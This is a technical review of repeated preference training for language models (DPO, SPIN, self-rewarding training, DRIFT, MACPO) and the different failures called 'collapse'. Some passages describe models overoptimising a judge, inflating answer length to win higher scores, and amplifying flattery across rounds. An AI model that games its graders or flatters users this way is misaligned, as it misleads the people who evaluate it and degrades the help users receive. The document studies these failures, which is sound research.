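# Repeated preference training of strong language models and the risk of collapse

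## Preference training, repeated rounds and the meanings of collapse

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is labeled better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. Developers do this after a model has learned from a large body of text, to bring its answers closer to what people want, an aim called alignment. The trained model can then write answers for new pairs, so developers can repeat the procedure as often as they like. The first repeats often help, but later ones may change nothing or undo part of the gain. Researchers have used the word "collapse" for quite different problems.

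### From imitation to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so most of the mathematics uses log-probabilities, which are negative numbers that get closer to zero as an answer becomes more likely.

The simplest way to teach a model how to answer is supervised fine-tuning, which means training it to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

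$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before it. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable, but it has no term for answers the model should avoid.

Comparisons supply the missing information, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

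Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old assumption about choices. Every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Now take the model that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting. Its probability for each answer equals the probability under the original model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and this awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, for one pair:

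$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model before training, so $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since then. Beta sets how much a given change counts. With a large beta, a small departure from the reference is enough to produce a low loss, so the model stays close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. Training minimises the average loss over the pairs.

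Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 relative to the reference model and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The chosen answer is then about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as likely. The difference between the two changes is 5, and multiplying it by a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. When training began, the model and its reference were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69.

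The loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer had *fallen* by 1 and the rejected one by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, even though the model would be less likely to give the answer people preferred.

### One round and several

The original recipe had a single round of sampling answers, collecting judgments and training on the resulting pairs. In December 2023, Xu, Lee and colleagues turned it into a loop in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They mainly studied the Pairwise Cringe Loss, a rival to DPO that contrasts each token of a rejected answer with a likely alternative, but they also applied the loop to DPO and called the result Iterative DPO. In the first round, they trained on human preferences. In the second, the trained model wrote four answers to each new prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new pair. They then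 trained on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against a fixed older model rose from 50.2% after the first round to 53.6% after the second, which was the last.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) held the total number of pairs constant and varied the number of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave a higher peak and steadier training. The answers also grew longer over the rounds, which the researchers saw as an obstacle to further improvement.

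Each round of such a loop involves four choices. One is the source of the chosen answers, which can be people, a stronger model, weaker models, or the current version of the model in training, whose answers are called "on-policy". Another is the source of the rejected answers, which can be the low scorers from the same batch, the output of an older version, or the output of a model deliberately trained to behave badly. When Shen and colleagues replaced both answers in each pair, written by a mixture of outside models, with the model's own, the win rate on a common benchmark rose from 16.4% to 25.2%. But average length also rose by about a third, and after a correction for length the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%.

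A person, a reward model, or a language model instructed to grade then judges which answer is better. A designer can also skip the judge and label answers by their origin. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, marking the latest model's answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected to imitate users who always favour the newer version.

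The remaining choice is which model a round starts from and which model, the reference, it measures change against. Designers commonly use the previous round's model for both, but can return to the initial model each time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to move the reference forward. It studies reinforcement learning with an accurate reward, a close relative of DPO, and constructs an example in which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. If the reference stays fixed at that model, the average reward rises steadily while the best answer becomes exponentially rare, because the gains come from merely decent answers. Training then pushes the model only very weakly towards the best answer and can stall for an exponentially long time. Strengthening the pull towards the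 initial model does not solve this, because the pull must be weak enough to let the model improve. Periodically resetting the reference to the newest model allows a strong pull at every stage and still lets the final model end up far from the first.

That argument assumes that the reward is correct. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a small Llama model, using each round's model as the next round's reference. Without added false labels, the win rate over the supervised starting point rose from 58.2% to 62.0% to 63.9%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in one pair out of ten, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. They attribute the fall to errors from one round entering the next round's reference and accumulating there. This seems plausible, but noise is probably not the only cause, because a reference blended from all the earlier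 models did better even without the false labels, reaching 70.8% in the third round.

### When the teacher is weaker than the student

All these designs assume that someone can supply good answers, or at least recognise them. This may stop being true for very capable models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's wishes. Researchers cannot easily experiment on models far beyond their own understanding, so the OpenAI group proposed studying an analogous problem in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system.

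The experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model on correct labels and record its performance. They train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Finally they train the same large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

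When Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2 to teach GPT-4 standard language tasks, the student recovered roughly half the gap between its teacher's performance and the ceiling. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80% (invented figures), a student that recovered half the gap would score 70%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confident predictions raised recovery to nearly 80% of the gap. Recovery was poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment.

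A strong student model might outdo its weak teacher because it may already represent the task well from earlier training, in which case the weak labels only need to bring out what it has learned. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may be easier than the problem it imitates, that of humans supervising a superhuman model. First, large models have read a great deal of text by competent humans, so human-level performance may be easier to bring out than superhuman performance. Second, a future model will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it could learn to copy its supervisors' errors more readily than GPT-4 copies those of a small network.

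In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the set-up to written answers instead of labels. They split a dataset in half and trained small teachers (7 to 8 billion parameters) on the good answers in one half. The teachers then answered the questions in the other half, and a 70-billion-parameter student learned from their answers. After that, the student had access only to the questions, not to the good answers in the dataset.

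### Seven failures under one name

The word "collapse" came to preference training from research on model collapse, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as the decline in a model's output when it trains repeatedly on data from its own earlier versions instead of on independent real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For example, two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Borrowed terms add to the confusion. In some of the work that Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed, "coverage collapse" means that rare examples vanish from a model's output, whereas Huang and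 colleagues use it to mean that the best answers become improbable.

Papers on repeated preference training use "collapse", or a similar term, for at least seven kinds of failure. These can occur together, but each needs to be measured separately.

*Signal loss* means that the chosen and rejected answers become so alike that training on them changes little. DPO trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and if the two are nearly the same, these effects nearly cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured signal loss by the gap between the two answers' scores from an outside judge and by the similarity of the model's internal representations of them. In a model that graded its own answers, the score gap shrank ninefold over the rounds. Shen and colleagues also found that a model's own answers closely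 resemble one another, but they suspect a different harm, in which forcing apart two near-identical answers produces exaggerated updates and long, uninformative text.

*Concentration* occurs when the model's output narrows until a few answers hold nearly all the probability. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit; if one of them takes 99% of the probability, entropy drops to 0.08 bits. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that repeated rounds can lower entropy in this way under some settings, and call the result entropy collapse.

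A model can also start to produce *degenerate text*, such as endless repetition. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a cruder method that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's reduced weight for pairs that the model already separates well. The trained model wrote the word "when" over and over when asked for a summary. Xu and colleagues counted repeated three-word sequences and found an average of about 15 per answer from a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with fewer than one from human writers. Perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is misleading here because a loop is very easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also compute it on short slices of text, without the repetition that came before.

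*Likelihood displacement* is the case from the worked example in which the chosen answer loses probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment* and defined it as occurring when the loss has fallen but the average log-probability of the chosen answers is lower after training than before. This is harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean the same, but it may move to others. When they trained small models to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. This can happen in a single round of training.

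In *overoptimisation*, the judge's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Measuring this requires a second, better judge whose scores the language model is not trained to raise. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human opinion and trained much smaller reward models on its judgements. They then trained the language model to raise the small models' scores and tracked both kinds of score.

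*Trait amplification* is the growth of an unwanted tendency, such as flattery, from round to round. Roe and colleagues have a language model score the trait out of 100. They count a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later is at least 15 points higher than that of the model in which they first planted the trait. Amplification differs from concentration, though the two are easy to confuse. In some of their runs, the model's output at first became more varied as the trait grew.

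The last of the seven meanings is *falling scores*, where results from a fixed judge on a fixed test set rise for a round or two and then fall. It is the broadest meaning, since most of the others could cause it. Lyu and colleagues report this kind of collapse in a study of how to "continually improve the alignment of strong students" through preference pairs "without collapse". To show the danger, they tested two methods that rely on the model's own answers. SPIN pairs reference answers with the model's own, which are marked as rejected. Its average score from an outside reward model fell from 51.6 to 46.0 between the first and second rounds. In self-rewarding training, where the model grades itself, the average rose from 55.0 to 56.6 and then fell to 55.6, though scores were still improving on one of the three test sets. Lyu and colleagues attribute both declines to model collapse caused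 by training on the model's own output. The scores are compatible with that explanation, but they would look much the same under signal loss or overoptimisation.

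## Self-rewarding training and the use of old answers as negatives

SPIN and self-rewarding training, the two methods whose scores fell in Lyu and colleagues' tests, both appeared in January 2024. In the original papers, their scores rose in every round the researchers ran. SPIN needs a supply of good answers but no judge, while self-rewarding training has the model grade its own answers, so it needs no good answers after the start.

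### SPIN and its ceiling

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, began with a model that had already learned to imitate a set of example answers. Further imitation hardly helped, yet the model's answers were still worse than the examples, so they built preference pairs with the example answer as chosen and the model's own answer to the same prompt as rejected. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the previous round's model as the reference. The newly trained model then generated the rejected answers for the next round.

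If every round of training reached its best possible result, the model would change like this:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after round $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the examples come from. Each round raises the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of answers it gives too often. With beta at 2, each round halves the remaining gap in log-probability (before rescaling). With beta below one half, each round overshoots the target by more than the last, which fits the researchers' advice to raise beta as the model gets close. Once the model matches the examples, chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution. Any pair is then as likely to turn up in reverse, so their effects cancel on average and training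 stops. In SPIN, this loss of training signal is the intended outcome.

The gains did shrink over the four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points coming in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about one point in the last two together. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples limits how good the model can get. In their experiment the limit was fairly high, because the dataset, which they describe as human-annotated, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. A very capable model might already write better answers than its examples, but SPIN would still mark its answers as rejected and so train the model to get worse.

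### A model that grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this ceiling. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, a separate fixed model generated new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. The model in training then graded its own answers out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It graded each answer three times, and the scores were averaged to reduce noise. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The researchers counted the supervised training as the first of three iterations, so there were only two rounds of preference training.

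On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% before the first round to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The model also became a better judge, although the rounds included no new training examples for grading. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. If that continued, the model's judging would improve along with its answers and would not limit its progress.

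Other results were less encouraging. The average answer more than doubled in length, and language models used as judges tend to rate long answers more highly. Scores on some knowledge tests fell, for example from 57.5 to 53.1 on a set of hard science questions. A blind comparison on 50 prompts matched the automatic judge's results, but the researchers did the judging themselves. They expected the improvement to level off eventually and had not tested safety.

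### Why the training signal can fade

Wang and colleagues argue that self-rewarding training undermines its own signal, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. Their argument uses the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. Write $m$ for the margin inside the loss, $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and the reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out. For one pair, this leaves

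$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

The weight is between 0 and 1. It starts each round at 0.5, because the model and its reference are then identical, and falls as the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The direction is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely.

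The simplest example of the vanishing direction is a model that describes each answer by a short list of features $\varphi(x,y)$ and gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \varphi(x,y))$. In this model, the direction is exactly $\varphi(x,y_w) - \varphi(x,y_l)$. Suppose the chosen answer has features (0.9, 0.4) and the rejected one (0.1, 0.3). The direction is (0.8, 0.1), with a length of about 0.8. If the rejected answer improves to (0.8, 0.4), the direction shrinks to (0.1, 0), about one-eighth as long. If two answers had the same features, the model would learn nothing from the pair, even if their wording differed.

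For a neural network, Wang and colleagues prove that the length of the direction is at most $C\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_w - \mathbf{h}_l\rVert$, where $\mathbf{h}_w$ and $\mathbf{h}_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. The proof uses the mean value theorem and assumes that each answer has one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with that representation. $C$ depends on the pair of answers, so the bound is useful only if $C$ does not grow as the answers converge.

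The measurements fit the argument. Over four rounds of self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap shrank ninefold while the representations rapidly became more similar. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers, so a change in Llama's own grading cannot explain the smaller gap.

### Old negatives and a temporary future model

The remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and the chosen answers from a slightly more advanced one. Each round starts with the current model and 5,000 prompts.

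1. The current model and the initial model, meaning the one from before any preference training, each write seven answers to every prompt. The current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. This will often be one of the initial model's, but the method does not insist on it.
3. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current model into a temporary "future" model.
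4. The future model writes seven more answers to each prompt, and the current model grades them. If the best of them beats the chosen answer from step 2, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays.
5. The researchers discard the future model and train the current model on the improved pairs.

Each round therefore involves two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of the other methods. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 5.96%. GPT-4o was the judge, so the figures cannot be compared with those of Yuan and colleagues.

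| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 5.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 6.83 |
| Imitating the model's own best-graded answers | 6.71 | 7.33 | 6.96 | 5.59 |
| Self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Self-rewarding with old negatives only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Old negatives and future model | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

Old negatives alone account for nearly all of the final gain over plain self-rewarding. The future model matters a little more once the benchmark corrects for length. Plain self-rewarding then ends at 19.92%, old negatives at 25.73% and the full method at 27.94%, up from 20.48% after its first round. (One table in the paper has 24.08% for that first round, but the other three that list it agree on 20.48%.)

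Plain self-rewarding also improved in every round, even as its score gap shrank ninefold. On two other benchmarks it slipped slightly in the last round, but only one of them reports a margin of error, and the drop there was smaller than that margin. A model can therefore keep improving while its training signal weakens, though in this experiment the weaker signal seems to have limited how much it improved.

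The evidence that old negatives help strong models is weaker. With Llama 3.1 70B, plain self-rewarding reached 32.91% and the full method 33.66%. After correction for length, the figures were 35.57% and 38.70%. The ninefold shrinkage was in the 8B model, so the larger model may have lost less signal. It may also have been a better judge, able to find a useful difference between two good answers.

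The choice of judge affected the results. When a separate 13-billion-parameter model judged the 8B model's answers, plain self-rewarding reached 28.94%, about the same as old negatives had achieved with self-grading. The full method reached 35.40% with that judge, but its length-corrected rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87% between the two rounds. Keeping the two answers in a pair far apart does not prevent the model from learning to get higher scores by writing longer answers.

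The paper's informal explanation, given in an appendix, is that old negatives keep the margin $m$ large and therefore the gradient strong. This is a slip, because a larger margin reduces the gradient's weight, so any benefit from old negatives must come from the gradient's direction.

### Real complaints as negatives

Developers of a deployed chatbot already have a supply of old, bad answers in the replies its users complained about. *DRIFT*, by a separate group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), took such replies from a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions, finding dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. The reply that disappointed the user is the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a new one from the current model, which is given the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better.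 The method assumes that the new answer is better without having a judge compare the two, which is plausible when a newer model is correcting the known mistakes of an older one.

The researchers ran DRIFT for five rounds on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the model's score rose from 48.66 to a peak of 52.47 in the fourth round, then fell to 51.22 in the fifth. SPIN and a form of iterative DPO peaked after one round and then declined. In a sample of 50 prompts, DRIFT's answers covered more of the range of high-scoring responses than those of the other two methods, so there was no sign that DRIFT had narrowed the model's answers more than they had.

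The main experiment was a little unfair to iterative DPO, because its chosen answers were generated with access to the complaint and its rejected answers were not. When the researchers removed this difference, iterative DPO scored 49.66 after two rounds instead of 46.17 and no longer declined. DRIFT scored 51.04 under the same conditions. Part of iterative DPO's apparent collapse therefore came from the way its pairs were made.

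Answer length also accounts for some of DRIFT's advantage. After two rounds, the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.69% to 46.64%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.73% to 42.72%. A brief warm-up on 491 pairs before the first round had already raised the corrected rate to 42.06%. With a second dataset, the corrected rate ended lower than it started.

DRIFT also proves that the average gradient stays above a fixed size. But the proof assumes that a steady share of pairs keeps both a reasonable weight and a reasonable difference in direction, and it is doubtful whether this holds over many rounds. A strong gradient could also point the wrong way. Once a model is far better than the source of its old negatives, the most consistent difference between new and old answers may be style. Roe and colleagues study trait amplification with pairs much like these.

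### Is this model collapse?

Some researchers trace the failures of self-training to model collapse, an idea that became prominent through work by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. A toy example is to draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, estimate the curve's centre and spread from them, draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, and each round builds on the last estimate, so after 100 repeats the expected variance is about 37% of the original.

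This depends on throwing the real data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the error stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the real data rather than replacing them. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on this growing mixture can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

Collapse also depends on training on the model's unfiltered output. A judge who can recognise good answers adds information that this output lacks, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of human filtering, as in RLHF, to future work. Their results and Shumailov's therefore do not show what happens in preference training, where every pair records a choice of one answer over another.

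The comparison is weak for SPIN, because its chosen answers come from the same fixed examples in every round and the model's own output is used only as negatives. A decline under SPIN needs another explanation, such as examples no better than what the model already writes. Self-rewarding training is closer, because the model learns to favour its own answers and no outside judge corrects it. The second row of the table, where the 8B model imitated its own best-graded answers, is closer still. That model peaked at 7.33% and then fell to 5.59%, slightly below its starting point. Plain self-rewarding also used answers the model had written and graded itself, but it rose to 19.69%. The main difference was that it had rejected answers to learn from. Training on a model's own output was evidently not enough to cause a decline within four rounds.

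### What the theory guarantees

It is puzzling that a self-rewarding model improves at all if it receives no outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation with proofs, but it simplifies the reward. The reward in its analysis is the model's own log-probability, $r_t = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, rather than a grade the model gives in words. The answer with the highest reward is therefore the one the model is most likely to give.

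With this reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the formula behind DPO becomes $\pi_t^{\,1/\beta}$, so the ideal new model is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With beta at 1, each round squares the probabilities. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% moves to 69% and 31%, then 84% and 16%, then 96% and 4%, whether or not the first answer is correct.

This can still be useful, because a model often knows more than a random sample of its output shows. Fu and colleagues measure how far a model is from committing itself by a quantity $\kappa$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If that answer always has a probability of 1%, $\kappa$ is 100. They prove that in hard cases a single round will often leave the model giving its favourite answer no more than half the time, unless the number of training pairs $n$ is large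 compared with the initial value $\kappa_0$. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which its favourite still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A=\sqrt{1/c}, \qquad B=\sqrt{\kappa_0/(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the favourite answer has on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is its smallest log-probability lead over the runner-up. $B$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers conclude from this that repetition overcomes a poor start.

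That conclusion looks too strong. Their definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and $B$ cannot exceed $A$. Removing $B$ would therefore at most halve the bound. A poor initial model still affects the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow.

The larger limitation is that the theorem concerns confidence. It proves that the model concentrates on its most likely answers, which benefits users only if those answers are good. The researchers write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They defend the simplified reward by citing work in which raw log-probabilities outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where a model's most likely answer is perhaps often the right one.

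### How good the model's judgement must be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, varied the quality of the model's judgement directly. They treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct and measured how often a model agreed with them when judging its own current answers. Over three ordinary rounds of self-rewarding training on a safety task, Llama 3.1 8B's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and two Qwen models also did well. Llama 3.2 3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Its starting answers were about as good as the other models', so starting quality does not explain the difference.

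The researchers then altered the verdicts that the 8B model learned from. Its verdicts originally matched GPT-5's in 84.8% of cases. Reversing 5% of the correct ones lowered agreement to 80.6% and removed almost all of the improvement. Reversing 15% lowered agreement to 72.1%, and answer quality fell by 13.3 points over three rounds. Correcting some of the wrong verdicts instead raised the final quality to 95.6%.

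Most of the damage came after the first round. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary self-rewarding with a version that used a frozen judge. The first update was the same in both. When the judge started at 72.1% agreement, quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When it started at only 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Ordinary self-rewarding uses the same parameters to write and grade answers, so an update based on bad verdicts can also make the next verdicts worse. Yuan and colleagues observed the reverse, with answers and judgement improving together.

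Improvement turned into decline at a different level of agreement for the 3B model, so 80% is not a general threshold. Developers would have to find the threshold for each model and task, and they would need a judge they already trust to measure agreement. Such a judge may not exist for a model more capable than its supervisors.

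## MACPO: good answers from other models, bad answers from the model itself

MACPO, short for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, labels each answer good or bad according to which model wrote it, so it needs no judge to compare answers. Lyu and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR in 2025, use three small models as weak teachers and one large model as the strong student. The student learns to prefer the teachers' answers to those of a version of itself trained to answer badly. The teachers then learn from the student in the same way, so their answers are better in the next round.

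The researchers argue that a model trained to favour its own answers eventually gets worse, so its good examples should come from other models, whose answers they call unfamiliar. They think its bad examples should be its own answers, which they call familiar, because a model gains most from unlearning the mistakes it is likely to make. MACPO outscored every method they compared it with, but the evidence for their explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the method works.

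### A good and a bad version of each model

Lyu and colleagues ran MACPO on three datasets. Two are the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. The third is PKU-SafeRLHF, which has safety labels as well as preferences. They took 10,000 training examples from each dataset and split them in half, using the preferred and rejected answers for the first 5,000 questions and keeping only the questions for the rest.

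The teachers were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the student was Llama 2 70B. All four were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers made a good and a bad version of each. The good teachers learned to imitate the preferred answers in the first half of the data, and the bad teachers learned to imitate the rejected ones. One good teacher then answered the questions in the second half, and the good student learned to imitate its answers. The bad student learned in the same way from a bad teacher. The four bad models then stayed frozen while the good ones went through preference training.

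### What happens in a round

Every round uses the 5,000 questions from the second half of the data.

1. Each good teacher answers every question. The answer with the lowest perplexity under the good student becomes the chosen one.
2. The frozen bad student writes the rejected answer.
3. The good student trains on these pairs.
4. The updated student answers the same questions, and its answers become the chosen ones for all three teachers. Each teacher's rejected answers come from its own frozen bad version.
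5. The teachers train on their pairs, and the next round begins.

The student goes first because Lyu and colleagues found that it initially lagged behind its teachers. The 70B model took about two hours to answer all the questions and a small model took about five minutes, so extra teachers add little time.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, the student's perplexity is

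$$\text{PPL}_S(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P_S(y_m \mid x, y_{<m})}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. (The paper prints a sum in place of the product, evidently a slip.) Suppose one teacher gives an answer of two tokens, and the student assigns each a probability of 0.2. The perplexity is the square root of 5 × 5, which is 5. Another teacher gives an answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of the inverses is 64, and its fourth root is about 2.8. The longer answer is less likely as a whole (1.6% against 4%), but its tokens are on average easier to predict, so it becomes the chosen one.

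Lyu and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that an answer contains mistakes. The filter therefore relies on what the student already knows to pick its teachers' best answers. When there is only one teacher, the student learns from every answer because there are no others to choose from.

The training loss is the DPO loss plus an imitation term for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

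The added term is meant to keep chosen answers from losing probability, a failure called likelihood displacement. The student and the teachers all train with this loss for three rounds, with one pass over the pairs in each round.

### The scores, and where the lead comes from

The main scores come from a single 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The researchers convert its output to a 0-to-100 scale, and the table gives averages over the three test sets. In RLAIF, a 7-billion-parameter teacher graded the 70B model's answers. In RLCD, an untrained 70B model wrote both answers, one after a prompt for good behaviour and the other after a prompt for bad.

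| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a weak teacher (no preference pairs) | 49.41 | – | – |
| RLAIF | 53.61 | 53.25 | 53.34 |
| RLCD | 55.26 | 55.22 | 55.28 |
| SPIN | 51.62 | 46.02 | – |
| Self-rewarding | 54.96 | 56.57 | 55.62 |
| MACPO | 59.47 | 67.35 | 67.85 |
| MACPO with a randomly chosen teacher answer | 55.35 | 64.63 | 64.50 |

Most of MACPO's lead appeared in the second round. After the first, its harmlessness score on HH-RLHF was 59.20, about the same as RLCD's 59.23. The second round added about 11 points on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness, but only 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This was the first round in which the student learned from teachers that had been through preference training, so better teachers probably explain much of the jump.

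The third round added half a point on average, and only 0.06 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error and stopped after three rounds, so MACPO may still have been improving slowly, or it may already have reached its limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can *continually* improve, the question they set out to answer.

Lyu and colleagues' evidence that other methods collapse is also thin. The average score for self-rewarding training fell by less than one point in its last round. The scores for RLAIF and RLCD, which they extended to three rounds for comparison, barely changed. Only SPIN's score fell clearly, but their version took its chosen answers from a weak teacher instead of using good reference answers as the original did, which limits how much a model can learn from it.

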